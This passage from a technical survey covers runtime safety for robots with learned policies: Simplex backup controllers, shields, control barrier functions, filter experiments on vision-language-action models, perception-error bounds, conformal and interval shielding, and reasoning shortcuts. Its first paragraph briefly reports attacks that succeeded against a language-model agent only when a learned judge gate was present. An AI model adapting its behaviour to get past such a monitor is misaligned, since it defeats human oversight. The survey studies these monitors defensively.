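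In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, the 7-billion-parameter judge prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without a gate. But another 22 attacks succeeded only when the gate was present. Ray takes these as proof that blocking changed the agent's later behaviour, though some could be due to ordinary variation between runs.

None of this affects the badge rule, because its proof covers every sequence of proposals, including any the model makes after a refusal. The proof doesn't cover how many deliveries the robot completes. If the hospital installs a new language model, it has to measure the completion rate again with the gate on, because the new model may respond differently to refusals.

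## Safety filters on robot motion

When a gate blocks a tool call to open a medicine cabinet, the cabinet stays shut. Motion is harder to check because a moving robot keeps moving if a checker rejects its next command. The checker must therefore always supply a command, and must intervene while the robot still has room to stop.

### Backup controllers and shields

Engineers worked on this problem long before robots ran on language models. According to Crenshaw (2008), Lui Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) describes a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. In this design, called the Simplex architecture, a complex, unverified controller normally drives the machine, a monitor watches for imminent safety violations, and a simple, verified controller takes over when the monitor detects one. On the Boeing 777, for instance, the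 normal flight controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that a simpler secondary controller can stabilise. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops fighter jets from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs a fixed manoeuvre in which the jet rolls and then pulls up.

The proof relies on a set of recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this as a set of states from which the backup controller can keep the system in the set forever. The delivery robot's backup controller could simply brake. If the robot slows at 1 m/s², it needs half a metre to stop from 1 m/s, so at that speed a state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is more than half a metre away. The monitor has to switch to the backup controller slightly before the robot reaches that distance,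 because the robot keeps moving during the control step in which the monitor decides.

This argument does not depend on the complex controller, so the hospital can replace it with any policy. Zheng and colleagues, who apply Simplex to learned controllers, describe this as separating capability from authority. However, someone has to verify the backup controller. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) drops that requirement and relies on checks during operation instead.

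Simplex takes control away from the policy completely. A shield removes only the unsafe actions and leaves the policy to choose among the rest. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). A program computes the shield in advance from a discrete model that lists the possible states, the robot's actions and everything the surroundings might do in response. It starts with all states that are not themselves unsafe and removes those from which the robot can't be sure to stay safe:

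W₀ = all states except the unsafe ones
Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ with at least one action whose every possible outcome lies in Wₖ

The program stops when a round removes nothing, and the remaining set is W. In each state, the shield allows only actions that are certain to end in W.

Suppose a corridor ends at a staircase, and the last floor cell before it is so slippery that the robot may slide onto the stairs whatever it does. The staircase is unsafe, so the first round removes the slippery cell from W. The robot can stop in the cell before that, so that cell stays in W, but the shield forbids driving forward from it.

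The proof covers any policy that chooses from the modelled actions. Adding a driving mode requires recomputing the shield, and the model has to include everything that people in the corridor might do. The model also grows quickly. With 100 floor cells, a robot and three people can occupy 100⁴, or 100 million, combinations of positions, before counting speeds.

### The control barrier function

A safety filter avoids this enormous table by working with continuous quantities. Let x be the robot's state and u its motion command, and suppose the state changes according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. Engineers choose a function h, called a control barrier function, that is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative in unsafe states. The filter then requires that the rate of change of h satisfy

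ḣ ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In the simplest case it multiplies h by a positive constant, also written α. The robot may then approach the boundary quickly while it is far away, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

With a constant α, a short calculation shows why this is enough. The derivative of e^(αt)·h is e^(αt)·(ḣ + αh), which the condition keeps from being negative. So e^(αt)·h never falls below its starting value, and therefore

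h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt)

If the robot starts in a safe state, the right-hand side is never negative, and the robot stays safe.

Because ḣ = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) depends linearly on u, the condition is a simple linear limit on the commands. Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one nearest to the policy's:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ ≥ −α(h(x))

A standard solver can do this in a few milliseconds or less.

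For the delivery robot driving straight at a wall, let d be the distance to the wall and 0.5 m the minimum distance, so h = d − 0.5. If the robot approaches at speed v, then ḣ = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.5). At a distance of 1.5 m, with α = 1 per second, the limit is 1 m/s. The filter then leaves a policy output of 0.6 m/s unchanged and reduces an output of 2 m/s to 1 m/s. The limit falls to 0.5 m/s at a distance of 1 m and to zero at 0.5 m.

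The filter chooses the permitted command nearest to the policy's command. Which commands are permitted doesn't depend on the policy's command, so the proof covers every policy, like a proof for tool calls that assumes nothing about the model's output.

### What the proof needs

The calculation assumes that the robot moves exactly as f and g describe. For robot arms, *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) filters joint speeds, and its guarantee extends to the arm's full dynamics only if a lower-level controller follows those speeds closely enough.

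The motors and brakes must also be strong enough. A robot that approaches the wall at 1 m/s from a distance of 1.5 m has 1 m to stop before it reaches the boundary. If its brakes can slow it by only 0.4 m/s², it needs 1.25 m and will cross the boundary however quickly the filter reacts. A larger α permits faster approaches, which require harder braking.

Reaction time matters for a similar reason. If the robot is approaching at 1 m/s and the distance reading is 0.3 seconds old, a reading of 1.5 m means the true distance is 1.2 m. The filter then permits 1 m/s when the correct limit is 0.7 m/s. Measurement errors have the same effect.

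Finally, a safe command has to exist at every moment. If a person walks towards the robot at speed w, the limit becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.5) − w. At d = 1.5 m and w = 1.5 m/s, the limit is −0.5 m/s, so the robot has to reverse. If there is a bed behind it, no command satisfies both limits, and the optimisation problem has no solution. The theorem doesn't cover this case, so the designer has to decide what the robot does.

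These conditions depend on the robot's body and surroundings, not on the policy, so a heavier load or a faster driving mode may require a new analysis even if the policy stays the same.

### Experiments with vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet" directly into motion commands. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the filter AEGIS for such models and the benchmark SafeLIBERO to test it. In the benchmark, a simulated Franka Panda arm does 16 household tasks with an obstacle near the target object or in the arm's path.

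AEGIS first uses a vision-language model to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, depth cameras measure its surface, and AEGIS encloses it in an ellipsoid. A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's gripper, and h is the distance between the two. Hu and colleagues tested the filter over 1,600 episodes with the policy π0.5. Collisions fell from 82.9% of episodes to 31.1%, and task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the unfiltered arm often knocked obstacles into positions where they hid the target. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

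Hu and colleagues also prove that the filtered gripper never hits the obstacle, assuming that the system identifies the right obstacle and that each ellipsoid completely encloses its object. The collision rate was still 31%, and they attribute the remaining collisions to failures of these assumptions and to parts of the arm behind the gripper, which the filter doesn't cover.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) covers more of the arm, with five ellipsoids on the gripper, wrist and forearm. The filter also tracks moving obstacles by following points on them from one camera image to the next. The test had six conditions, from a stationary obstacle to one that travels 300 mm back and forth, with 624 episodes in each. In one of the moving conditions, 46.0% of episodes ended in a collision without a filter, 22.4% with the complete system, and 18.4%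 when the filter received the obstacle's exact shape and motion, so sensing errors explain only a small part of the remaining collisions. The filter does not cover the elbow or upper arm, and it only approximates how the links move. If no safe command exists, it executes the policy's original command. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

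Wilkinson and colleagues use a filter to protect the whole arm and whatever it is holding from collisions. Their program divides the workspace into small cells, marks the occupied ones, and solves Poisson's equation to get a smooth function h that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. The filter then applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object.

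| Filter | Collisions, without → with filter | Task success | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, static obstacles | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% | not reported |
| Agarwal, mostly moving obstacles | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 29.4% → 50.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, static obstacles | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 18.3% → 52.1% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the studies count collisions differently. Agarwal, for example, counts any episode in which the obstacle moves more than a millimetre from where it should be. But Wilkinson and colleagues also reran AEGIS under their own rules and specified which object was the obstacle. It still collided in 27.0% of episodes, about three times as often as the full-body filter, so misidentifying the obstacle is probably not the main cause of its collisions. Without protection for the held object,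 the full-body filter's collision rate rose from 8.8% to 23.3%.

The robot did not complete more tasks safely with the full-body filter than with AEGIS, though. It succeeded without a collision in 52.1% of episodes with the full-body filter and 54.4% with AEGIS. In one group of tasks, the full-body filter cut success from 49.5% to 39.0%. Many of these failures occurred when the policy reached for the wrong object and the filter kept the arm from touching it, which is arguably what a filter should do.

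There is less evidence from physical robots. Agarwal ran 16 episodes with a filter and 16 without on a small SO-101 arm, with a bottle or box in the way. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 episodes with the filter and 11 without it, and completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it. Wilkinson and colleagues demonstrated their filter on a Franka FR3 arm that put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace, but don't report success rates.

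To make the π0.5 policy faster, Agarwal shortened its input and halved the number of steps it uses to refine each motion. With the filter on and a moving obstacle, collisions hardly changed, at 22.9% compared with 22.4%, but task success fell by 4.2 percentage points. With static obstacles, collisions rose by 1.75 points. These results are roughly what the theory predicts, since task success depends on the policy and the barrier condition doesn't, but they come from a small change to one policy.

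### How interventions affect the policy

A filter can keep the arm safe but leave it in a position from which the policy can't continue. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured this on a real Franka arm with two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer. An obstacle blocked the direct path in every run. They tested two policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, with a filter based on AEGIS, and ran each combination 20 times.

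Without the filter, the arm collided in every run. With it, the arm had no collisions in 240 runs, whichever policy proposed the commands and however Huang and colleagues had trained it. This is good evidence that a filter can work with different policies, at least when there is a single obstacle that the cameras can see clearly. Task success varied much more:

| Policy and task | No filter | Filter, ordinary training | Filter, varied paths | Filter, avoidance training |
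|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

With ordinary training, the filter reduced success in three of the four cases, and π0.5 completed almost no tasks. The policies had learned by imitating human demonstrations, nearly all of which took the direct path. When the filter pushed the arm to one side, the policy received camera images of a situation its training had barely covered, and its next commands were unreliable.

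The remedy was to vary the demonstrations without adding more of them. For the "varied paths" training, people completed the tasks along curved and sideways paths with no obstacle present. For the avoidance training, they steered around an obstacle on different sides. Huang and colleagues prove that mixing in any share of such demonstrations brings the training data closer to the situations a filtered robot encounters, provided that these demonstrations resemble those situations more closely than ordinary ones do. The proof doesn't guarantee higher task success, but success rose in all four cases in the experiment.

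Better training did not make the filter unnecessary. Without the filter, the π0.5 policy trained on varied paths still collided in 20% of sponge runs with familiar obstacles and 50% of those with unfamiliar ones.

Another approach changes the filter to help the policy recover. When an obstacle blocks the policy's planned path, *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) computes a route around it and back to the original path. The filter then favors safe commands that follow this route. On SafeLIBERO, this method completed 49.7% of tasks without a collision, compared with 47.2% for AEGIS. The difference is about 8 episodes out of 320, which could easily be chance.

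### Filters that depend on a learned model

The filters above measure distances with depth sensors, so errors in the policy can't distort the measurements. But the filters still rely on learned models. AEGIS needs one to name the obstacle, and on the Franka FR3, Wilkinson and colleagues used a learned detector to mark the objects the arm was allowed to touch. A mistake there can remove protection from something the arm should avoid.

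*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, a filter that uses the policy's own attention to identify obstacles. It reads one of the attention heads in the policy, π0.5, a part of the network that weighs regions of the image by their relevance. KNOWS assumes that the object with the most attention is the one to be picked up, and treats everything else as an obstacle. Depth cameras still supply the positions, and the robot makes an emergency stop if no safe command exists. On an extended SafeLIBERO with moving obstacles, the arm collided in 27% of episodes with KNOWS, averaged over the four groups of tasks, and in 71% with a filter that fixed the obstacle's position at the start. With static obstacles, KNOWS did slightly worse than the other filter, with collisions in 27% of episodes compared with 21%, though the other filter had access to the simulator's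 exact data.

KNOWS is harder to carry over to a new policy than a filter that doesn't use the policy's internals. Its designers found the right attention head by examining four episodes with π0.5, and a successor policy would need a new search and new tests. They expect stronger policies to give clearer signals but haven't tested this. In 80 episodes of long tasks, weak early attention to the target object predicted failure well, so the filter's information is probably worst when the policy is about to fail. If no object clearly gets the most attention, KNOWS treats everything as an obstacle. It is more dangerous if the wrong object clearly gets the most attention, because the filter then stops protecting that object.

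A learned model can also help without being able to invalidate the safety proof. In Chen and Chandra's (2026) *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a vision-language model uses images from a mobile robot's camera to score how cautious the robot should be. The score sets α, up to a cap that the controller calculates from distance and speed. The barrier argument holds for any positive α, even one that changes over time, provided the robot can brake hard enough. A bad score can therefore make the robot too cautious or bring it uncomfortably close to someone, but it can't make the robot cross the boundary around a stationary obstacle.

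In simulation, the robot kept 1.55 m from a person and 1.14 m from a harmless object in the same place, while three controllers without vision treated both alike. The barrier condition has no term for a person's speed, so the robot could still collide with moving people, but the extra distance prevented some of these collisions. With the cap alone, the robot hit people crossing its path at 0.7 to 0.9 m/s. With the vision-language model, it avoided people crossing at up to 0.85 m/s. A stronger model could improve this. On five matched pairs of images, GPT-5.6's scores for people and objects differed by 0.80 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.14 for the small Qwen model on the robot, but GPT-5.6 was too slow to use while driving.

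Some filters replace the distance measurements too. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains a network to imitate a barrier filter from ordinary colour camera images alone. The network improved the collision-free rate of several navigation policies, but the original filter's proof doesn't apply to it. The paper leaves a single version that works in unseen environments to future work.

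Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, let the user state the constraint in words, such as "avoid the milk box". A learned critic estimates how close the robot will come to violating the constraint if it executes the proposed action and then behaves as safely as it can. If that is too close, the filter substitutes another action. In a simulated task of moving a block, the filter reduced the collision rate from 76% to 46%, but the success rate fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, the collision rate fell only from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6%. When the controller headed straight for the forbidden object in the block task, it hit familiar objects in 26% of runs and unfamiliar ones in 52%. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter offers no guarantees. The critic also takes its input from π0.5's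 internal representation, so it would probably need retraining for a policy with a different representation.

To train such a critic, someone has to label which situations count as failures. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether eleven vision-language models could do this. They showed each model 250 images in which the robot had disturbed a forbidden object and 250 in which it had not:

| Model | Failures detected | Safe images recognised | Overall accuracy |
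|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 77.6% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% | 64.0% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| Cosmos v3 Nano | 9.2% | 98.0% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0% | 74.8% | 52.4% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 1.6% | 100% | 50.8% |
| Cosmos v2-8b | 1.2% | 100% | 50.6% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
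| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

A model that always answers "no failure" would score 50%, and several models gave that answer almost every time. Even the best model overall missed 44% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected the most failures but also raised false alarms on nearly two thirds of the safe images.

Larger models did not consistently detect more failures. Qwen3-VL's detection rate rose from 0% with 8 billion parameters to 33.2% with 32 billion. But Cosmos v3 Super detected none, while the smaller Nano detected 9.2%. GPT-5.5 detected slightly fewer failures than GPT-5.4-mini but was more accurate overall because it gave fewer false alarms. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra were not tested and may do considerably better.

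## From sensor data to symbols

A planner works with predicates, which are statements such as "corridor 3 occupied" that are either true or false. It doesn't handle images or distances, so a neural component usually has to supply the predicates. *Grounding* is the link between a predicate and the state of the world it stands for. If the network classifies an occupied corridor as empty, the robot can drive into someone even if every later step is correct.

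### How an image becomes a predicate

In the simplest design, a vision network outputs a score between 0 and 1 for "there is a person in corridor 3", and an ordinary program compares the score with a threshold. Other systems ask a vision-language model. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) uses templates to turn the predicate "holding bowl" into "Is the agent holding a bowl?" and records the model's yes-or-no answer.

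Recording only a yes or no discards the probabilities the model computes for every possible next word. In *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, Azran and Keren (2026) rescale the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to add up to one. If the model gives 0.6 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the predicate gets a probability of 0.75. They then adjust these values using images with known answers.

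Suppose the hospital wants its robot never to enter a corridor while someone is in it. The argument for this needs two premises:

enter(c) ⇒ not occupied(c)  (proved about the planner)
person in c ⇒ occupied(c)  (assumed about the network)

Together, the two premises imply that the robot enters only empty corridors. A verifier can prove the first by examining the planner. The second is about people, so work on the planner's code cannot establish it. If the network misses one person, the proof about the planner remains correct, but the robot still enters an occupied corridor. The opposite error, reporting a person in an empty corridor, breaks no safety rule but can delay the antibiotics.

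### How errors accumulate

Perception errors accumulate in the same way as the violations that a gate's learned judge misses. If the network makes an error with probability ε at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one error in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

| Error rate per step | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% |
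| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% |

For small ε, the probability of at least one error depends almost entirely on the product εT. A detector with a tenth of the error rate that runs for ten times as many steps still has a 63% chance of making an error. At one reading per second, 1,000 steps take less than 17 minutes, so even the best detector in the table would probably make an error within a few days of continuous use.

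Robots also read many predicates. A task in Merler and colleagues' benchmark can require up to 120 readings, and one wrong value can make it fail. If errors were independent, a model with 99% accuracy per reading would get all 120 right only 30% of the time, while one with 99.9% accuracy would do so 89% of the time.

Merler and colleagues tested five open-weight vision-language models in two simulated settings. In a block-stacking task, the stronger models read most predicates almost perfectly. When the models supplied predicates to a classical planner, they solved 46% of the tasks on average, compared with 9% when they chose the actions themselves. But in household tasks, they solved 5% with the planner and 34% without it. Even the strongest models were less than 90% accurate on household predicates such as whether something was open or within reach.

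These errors caused the robot to fail at tasks but did not make it unsafe, because the simulator blocked any action whose preconditions were actually false, a protection that does not exist in a real corridor.

Real errors are rarely independent. Low sunlight, for instance, might blind the camera for a hundred readings in a row. Suppose errors fill whole blocks of 100 steps, and each block is bad with probability 0.001. The error rate per step is still 0.001, but a run of 1,000 steps contains only ten blocks, so the chance of at least one error falls from 63% with independent errors to 1%.

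That is less reassuring than it looks, because the expected number of wrong readings hasn't changed, and when glare comes, the robot can't see for 100 steps. Correlation also makes repeated readings less useful. A majority vote over three independent readings is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, which happens about three times in a million. If the same glare affects all three, the error rate stays at one in a thousand.

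Regardless of how errors are correlated, the chance of at least one error in T steps is at most εT, where ε is the error rate per step. For 1,000 steps at an error rate of 0.001, this bound is 100%, so it is uninformative.

### Planning for several possible states

A robot can also plan for several possible states instead of trusting the most likely one. In Azran and Keren's example, a kitchen robot has to put away some milk. The vision-language model gives a 60% probability that the top shelf is clear and 95% that the bottom shelf is. If errors are independent, multiplying gives the probability of each combination:

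| Top shelf | Bottom shelf | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 57% |
| Blocked | Clear | 38% |
| Clear | Blocked | 3% |
| Blocked | Blocked | 2% |

A planner that considers only the most likely state may use the top shelf and knock over a hidden jar. Azran and Keren's algorithm instead collects states from most to least likely, skipping impossible ones, until their combined probability reaches a chosen level. At a level of 90%, it keeps the first two states. The plan must then work in both, so the planner uses the bottom shelf.

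In their experiments, with GPT-4.1 supplying the probabilities, this approach raised planning success from 16.7% to 32.6% in block stacking and from 70.7% to 80.0% in a grocery task. But a level of 90% doesn't guarantee that the set contains the true state 90% of the time. Azran and Keren acknowledge this, and for levels from 90% to 99% they found that the actual rate differed from the level by up to 11 percentage points. The calculation also assumes that the model's errors on different predicates are independent, as does the planner in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026). That assumption may well fail, for example when the same glare hides both shelves.

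### Conformal shielding

Conformal prediction also produces a set of possible states, but it sets the size of the set from measured errors. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, combine it with a shield, which removes unsafe actions from a policy's choices. A simple version works like this:

1. **Calibrate.** Engineers collect images with known true states that the network did not see in training. They give each image an error score, such as one minus the probability that the network assigned to the true state, and sort the scores. With 825 images and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 785th smallest score.
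2. **Output a set.** For a new image, the program lists every state whose score would be no higher than the threshold. A sharp image may give one state and a blurred image four.
3. **Restrict the actions.** The shield allows an action only if it would allow it in every state on the list. If the robot may be either three metres or half a metre from the stairs, it can't drive forward, because that is unsafe at half a metre.

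The set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the chosen error rate, here 5%. This holds for any network, because a bad one produces larger sets. When the hospital installs a larger network, its engineers can calculate a new threshold from the same labelled images, as long as the new network didn't train on them.

The shield itself starts from a model with perfect perception. It allows an action if the robot could afterwards keep its probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps to at most λ. Scarbro and colleagues prove that, with perfect perception, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

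1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

provided that the robot starts in a safe state and always has an allowed action. This is the formula for accumulating errors again. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, the bound is 96%, which is nearly useless.

For imperfect perception, they aim to guarantee that each allowed action meets the shield's standard with probability at least 1 − α. They leave the proof, and any bound for complete runs, to future work.

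In their test, a simulated wheeled robot stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A network sorted camera images into 15 states according to the robot's distance from the line and angle to it. At each step the robot could go left, right or straight. It failed if it left the taxiway or turned too far, and it was stuck if the shield allowed no action. Scarbro and colleagues used the network's measured errors and a model of the robot to compute the probability of each outcome over up to 30 steps.

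The conformal shield generally made failure less likely than a shield that used the network's best guess. At a target of 95%, the robot also completed more runs. At 99% and 99.5%, the prediction sets were so large that the robot was very likely to get stuck.

### Why a new policy can break the calibration

Conformal prediction assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration images and the new image are equally probable in any order. The new image's error score is then equally likely to have any rank among all the scores, so it is among the worst 5% at most 5% of the time.

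But the images a robot receives depend on where it goes. Suppose the sets contain the true state for 99% of images from open corridors and 79% of images taken near the stairs. A robot that takes 20% of its images near the stairs has an overall coverage of

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 79% = 95%

Under a new policy, the robot takes a shortcut past the stairs, so 60% of its images now come from there. Overall coverage falls to 87%, even though the network is the same and the sets are as reliable in each place as before. Even under the old policy, the 95% was only an average, and coverage was much lower near the stairs, where the robot needed it most.

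Adding a shield also changes the robot's route. Scarbro and colleagues first calibrate on images from a robot that acts at random without a shield, so the images may not represent what the shielded robot will encounter. They suggest collecting new images with the shielded robot, recalibrating and repeating, but haven't yet tested whether this gives the guarantee they want. The original calibration is no longer enough once the policy changes, but this doesn't rule the method out, because other researchers have extended conformal prediction to some kinds of changing data.

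### Interval POMDP shielding

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring errors separately for each state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that has only indirect evidence about its true state. It includes the probability Z(o|s) that the network outputs o when the true state is s. A new policy may take the robot to the stairs more often, but it doesn't change how often the network misreads the stairs once the robot is there.

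Nobody knows Z exactly, so Scarbro and Mangal use labelled data to calculate an interval for each of its values. For example, if the network makes no errors on 1,000 images of occupied corridors, a 95% interval for its miss rate still extends to 0.37%. Scarbro and Mangal make the intervals wide enough that, with a chosen probability, all of them contain the true values.

During operation, the shield combines these intervals with the history of actions and network outputs. Scarbro and Mangal give a numerical example with two states, which could stand for a clear and an occupied corridor. The probability that the corridor is clear is initially between 40% and 60%. The network outputs "clear", which it does for 70% to 90% of clear corridors and 20% to 40% of occupied ones. Bayes' rule gives

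lowest: (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54%
highest: (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 87%

If the shield requires a probability of at least 60% that an action is safe, the robot can't enter, because the true probability might be only 54%. In larger models, the exact set of probabilities soon becomes too complicated to compute, so the shield uses a simpler set that contains it. This can block more actions, but it can't allow any that the exact set would block.

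The guarantee combines two numbers. β is the required probability that an action is one the shield would allow if it had the true state, and γ is the probability that such an action keeps the robot safe for one step. If the intervals contain the true error rates, the robot stays safe for H steps with probability at least

(βγ)ᴴ

With β = 0.95, γ = 1 and 20 steps, the guaranteed probability of avoiding failure is only 36%. In simulated taxiing with these values, 66% of runs avoided failure, so the bound held, but a 36% guarantee is too weak for a hospital robot. Guaranteeing 99% over the same 20 steps would require a β of about 0.9995, and the shield would then block many more actions.

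Scarbro and Mangal tested their shield with controllers that had learned by trial and error, using 200 simulated runs for each setting. They compared it with a simpler shield that also uses the history but treats the estimated error rates as exact. In a separate test they compared it with the conformal shield, using data from the earlier taxiing study. The table gives the setting with the fewest failures for each shield:

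| Test | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Interval | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Taxiing | Exact rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Grid with obstacles | Interval | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| Grid with obstacles | Exact rates | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Taxiing, conformal data | Interval | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Taxiing, conformal data | Conformal | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |

The interval shield prevented more failures than the simpler one, but on the grid it did so mostly by stopping the robot. The conformal shield had the fewest failures on its own data but completed almost no runs. With settings chosen to maximise safe completions, it completed 25% of runs, compared with 38% for the shield with exact rates. In the pole-balancing task, where the robot's observations nearly identified the true state, every shield completed 97% to 99% of runs safely. The largest test, with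 344 states, was too big for the interval shield.

None of these results shows how well the shields work under a new policy, because the comparison with the conformal shield assumed that the data didn't shift. The theoretical case for the interval method is good, but it depends on how finely the model divides the world into states. If the state "near the stairs" includes both a bright side and a dark side, and the new policy takes the agent to the dark side more often, the error rate for that state changes.

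Engineers have to measure Z again when they change the vision network or move the robot to a ward with different lighting. Scarbro and Mangal use intervals partly to guard against such changes, but intervals calculated from the old ward's images account only for sampling error, not for the effect of the new lighting.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

Calibrating either shield requires images labeled with the true state. Many neurosymbolic systems train without labels for their symbols, using only the correct final answers. The network can then learn a *reasoning shortcut*, which gives the right answers with the wrong symbols.

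*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains this with the example of a self-driving car. The car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and the network learns from images labelled only "stop" or "go". If the network outputs "red light" whenever there is a pedestrian, the car still stops every time it should.

There are four combinations of a pedestrian and a red light being present or absent. If neither is present, the network has to output neither symbol, or the car would stop for no reason. In each of the other three cases, it can output "pedestrian", "red light" or both, and the car will stop. That gives 3³ = 27 ways of using the two symbols, only one of them correct. More training images with the same kind of label can't distinguish between them.

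The mistake becomes dangerous when the symbols are used for a new task. Suppose a new rule lets the car go in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. Someone is crossing, but the network outputs only "red light", so the car drives on. A verifier could still prove that the car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is true. Marconato and colleagues warn that wrong grounding undermines this kind of verification. The car's accuracy on the original task won't reveal the error.

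Marra and colleagues give an even simpler example of a shortcut. A network receives three images of handwritten digits, and the only training signal is that the first two digits must add up to the third. The network can satisfy this rule by reading every image as zero. They describe the underlying problem as one of semantic alignment, which requires a symbol to mean the same thing in the network's output as in the specification.

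Labelling the symbols directly is the most obvious remedy, but it can be expensive. Adding another task can also help. If the car's training also includes emergencies, in which it should stop only for pedestrians, only four of the 27 possibilities remain, and all four identify pedestrians correctly, provided that the network recognises emergencies correctly. Another method, called bears, trains five to ten networks and encourages them to learn different shortcuts. Where the networks disagree about a symbol, the training data haven't determined its meaning, and engineers can label more examples of it.

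*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that networks which compare each input with labelled prototypes avoided shortcuts in its experiments. Pretraining the networks on the same labelled examples was less effective.

### Do larger pretrained models take fewer shortcuts?

A model trained on huge numbers of captioned images has had to distinguish pedestrians from traffic lights for many different purposes. Marconato and colleagues find it plausible that such training works like extra labels and extra tasks, but they think the evidence "calls for caution".

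The most favourable evidence comes from Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*. They used pretrained models of various sizes, with no further training, to supply symbols to a fixed program, and compared the results with Scallop, a system that trains its network using the program's final answers. The larger models came closer to Scallop's accuracy, and the largest exceeded it on questions about family relationships and scenes of simple objects.

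Scallop's remaining advantage was often spurious. Stein and colleagues examined cases in which Scallop gave the right answer and the pretrained model Gemini 2.0 Flash didn't. Scallop had the correct symbols in none of these cases for family relationships, 14% for object scenes and 16% for identifying leaves. This suggests that a pretrained model can avoid shortcuts learned from training on final answers. But the benefit may come from skipping that training rather than from the model's size. The comparison between sizes measured final accuracy, which can be high even when the symbols are wrong.

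Other results are less encouraging. Some systems train a network on symbol labels produced by a vision-language model. In *Concepts Worth Having* (2026), one such system was given images of simple coloured shapes and scored 0.96 out of 1 on its final task but only 0.57 on the symbols. A network trained with less than 1% of the human labels scored 0.94 on the task and 0.77 on the symbols, so a small number of human labels improved grounding more than the pretrained model did.

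Label quality also depends on what the images show. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), the best model's labels had precision and recall above 90% for images of birds, but barely above 30% for coloured shapes. The study left larger models to future work.

Researchers who compared model sizes found inconsistent effects. Size made little difference to accuracy in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025), where vision-language models supplied symbols to small programs. Merler and colleagues found that larger models usually planned better, and that GPT-5.2 did about as well as GPT-4.1.

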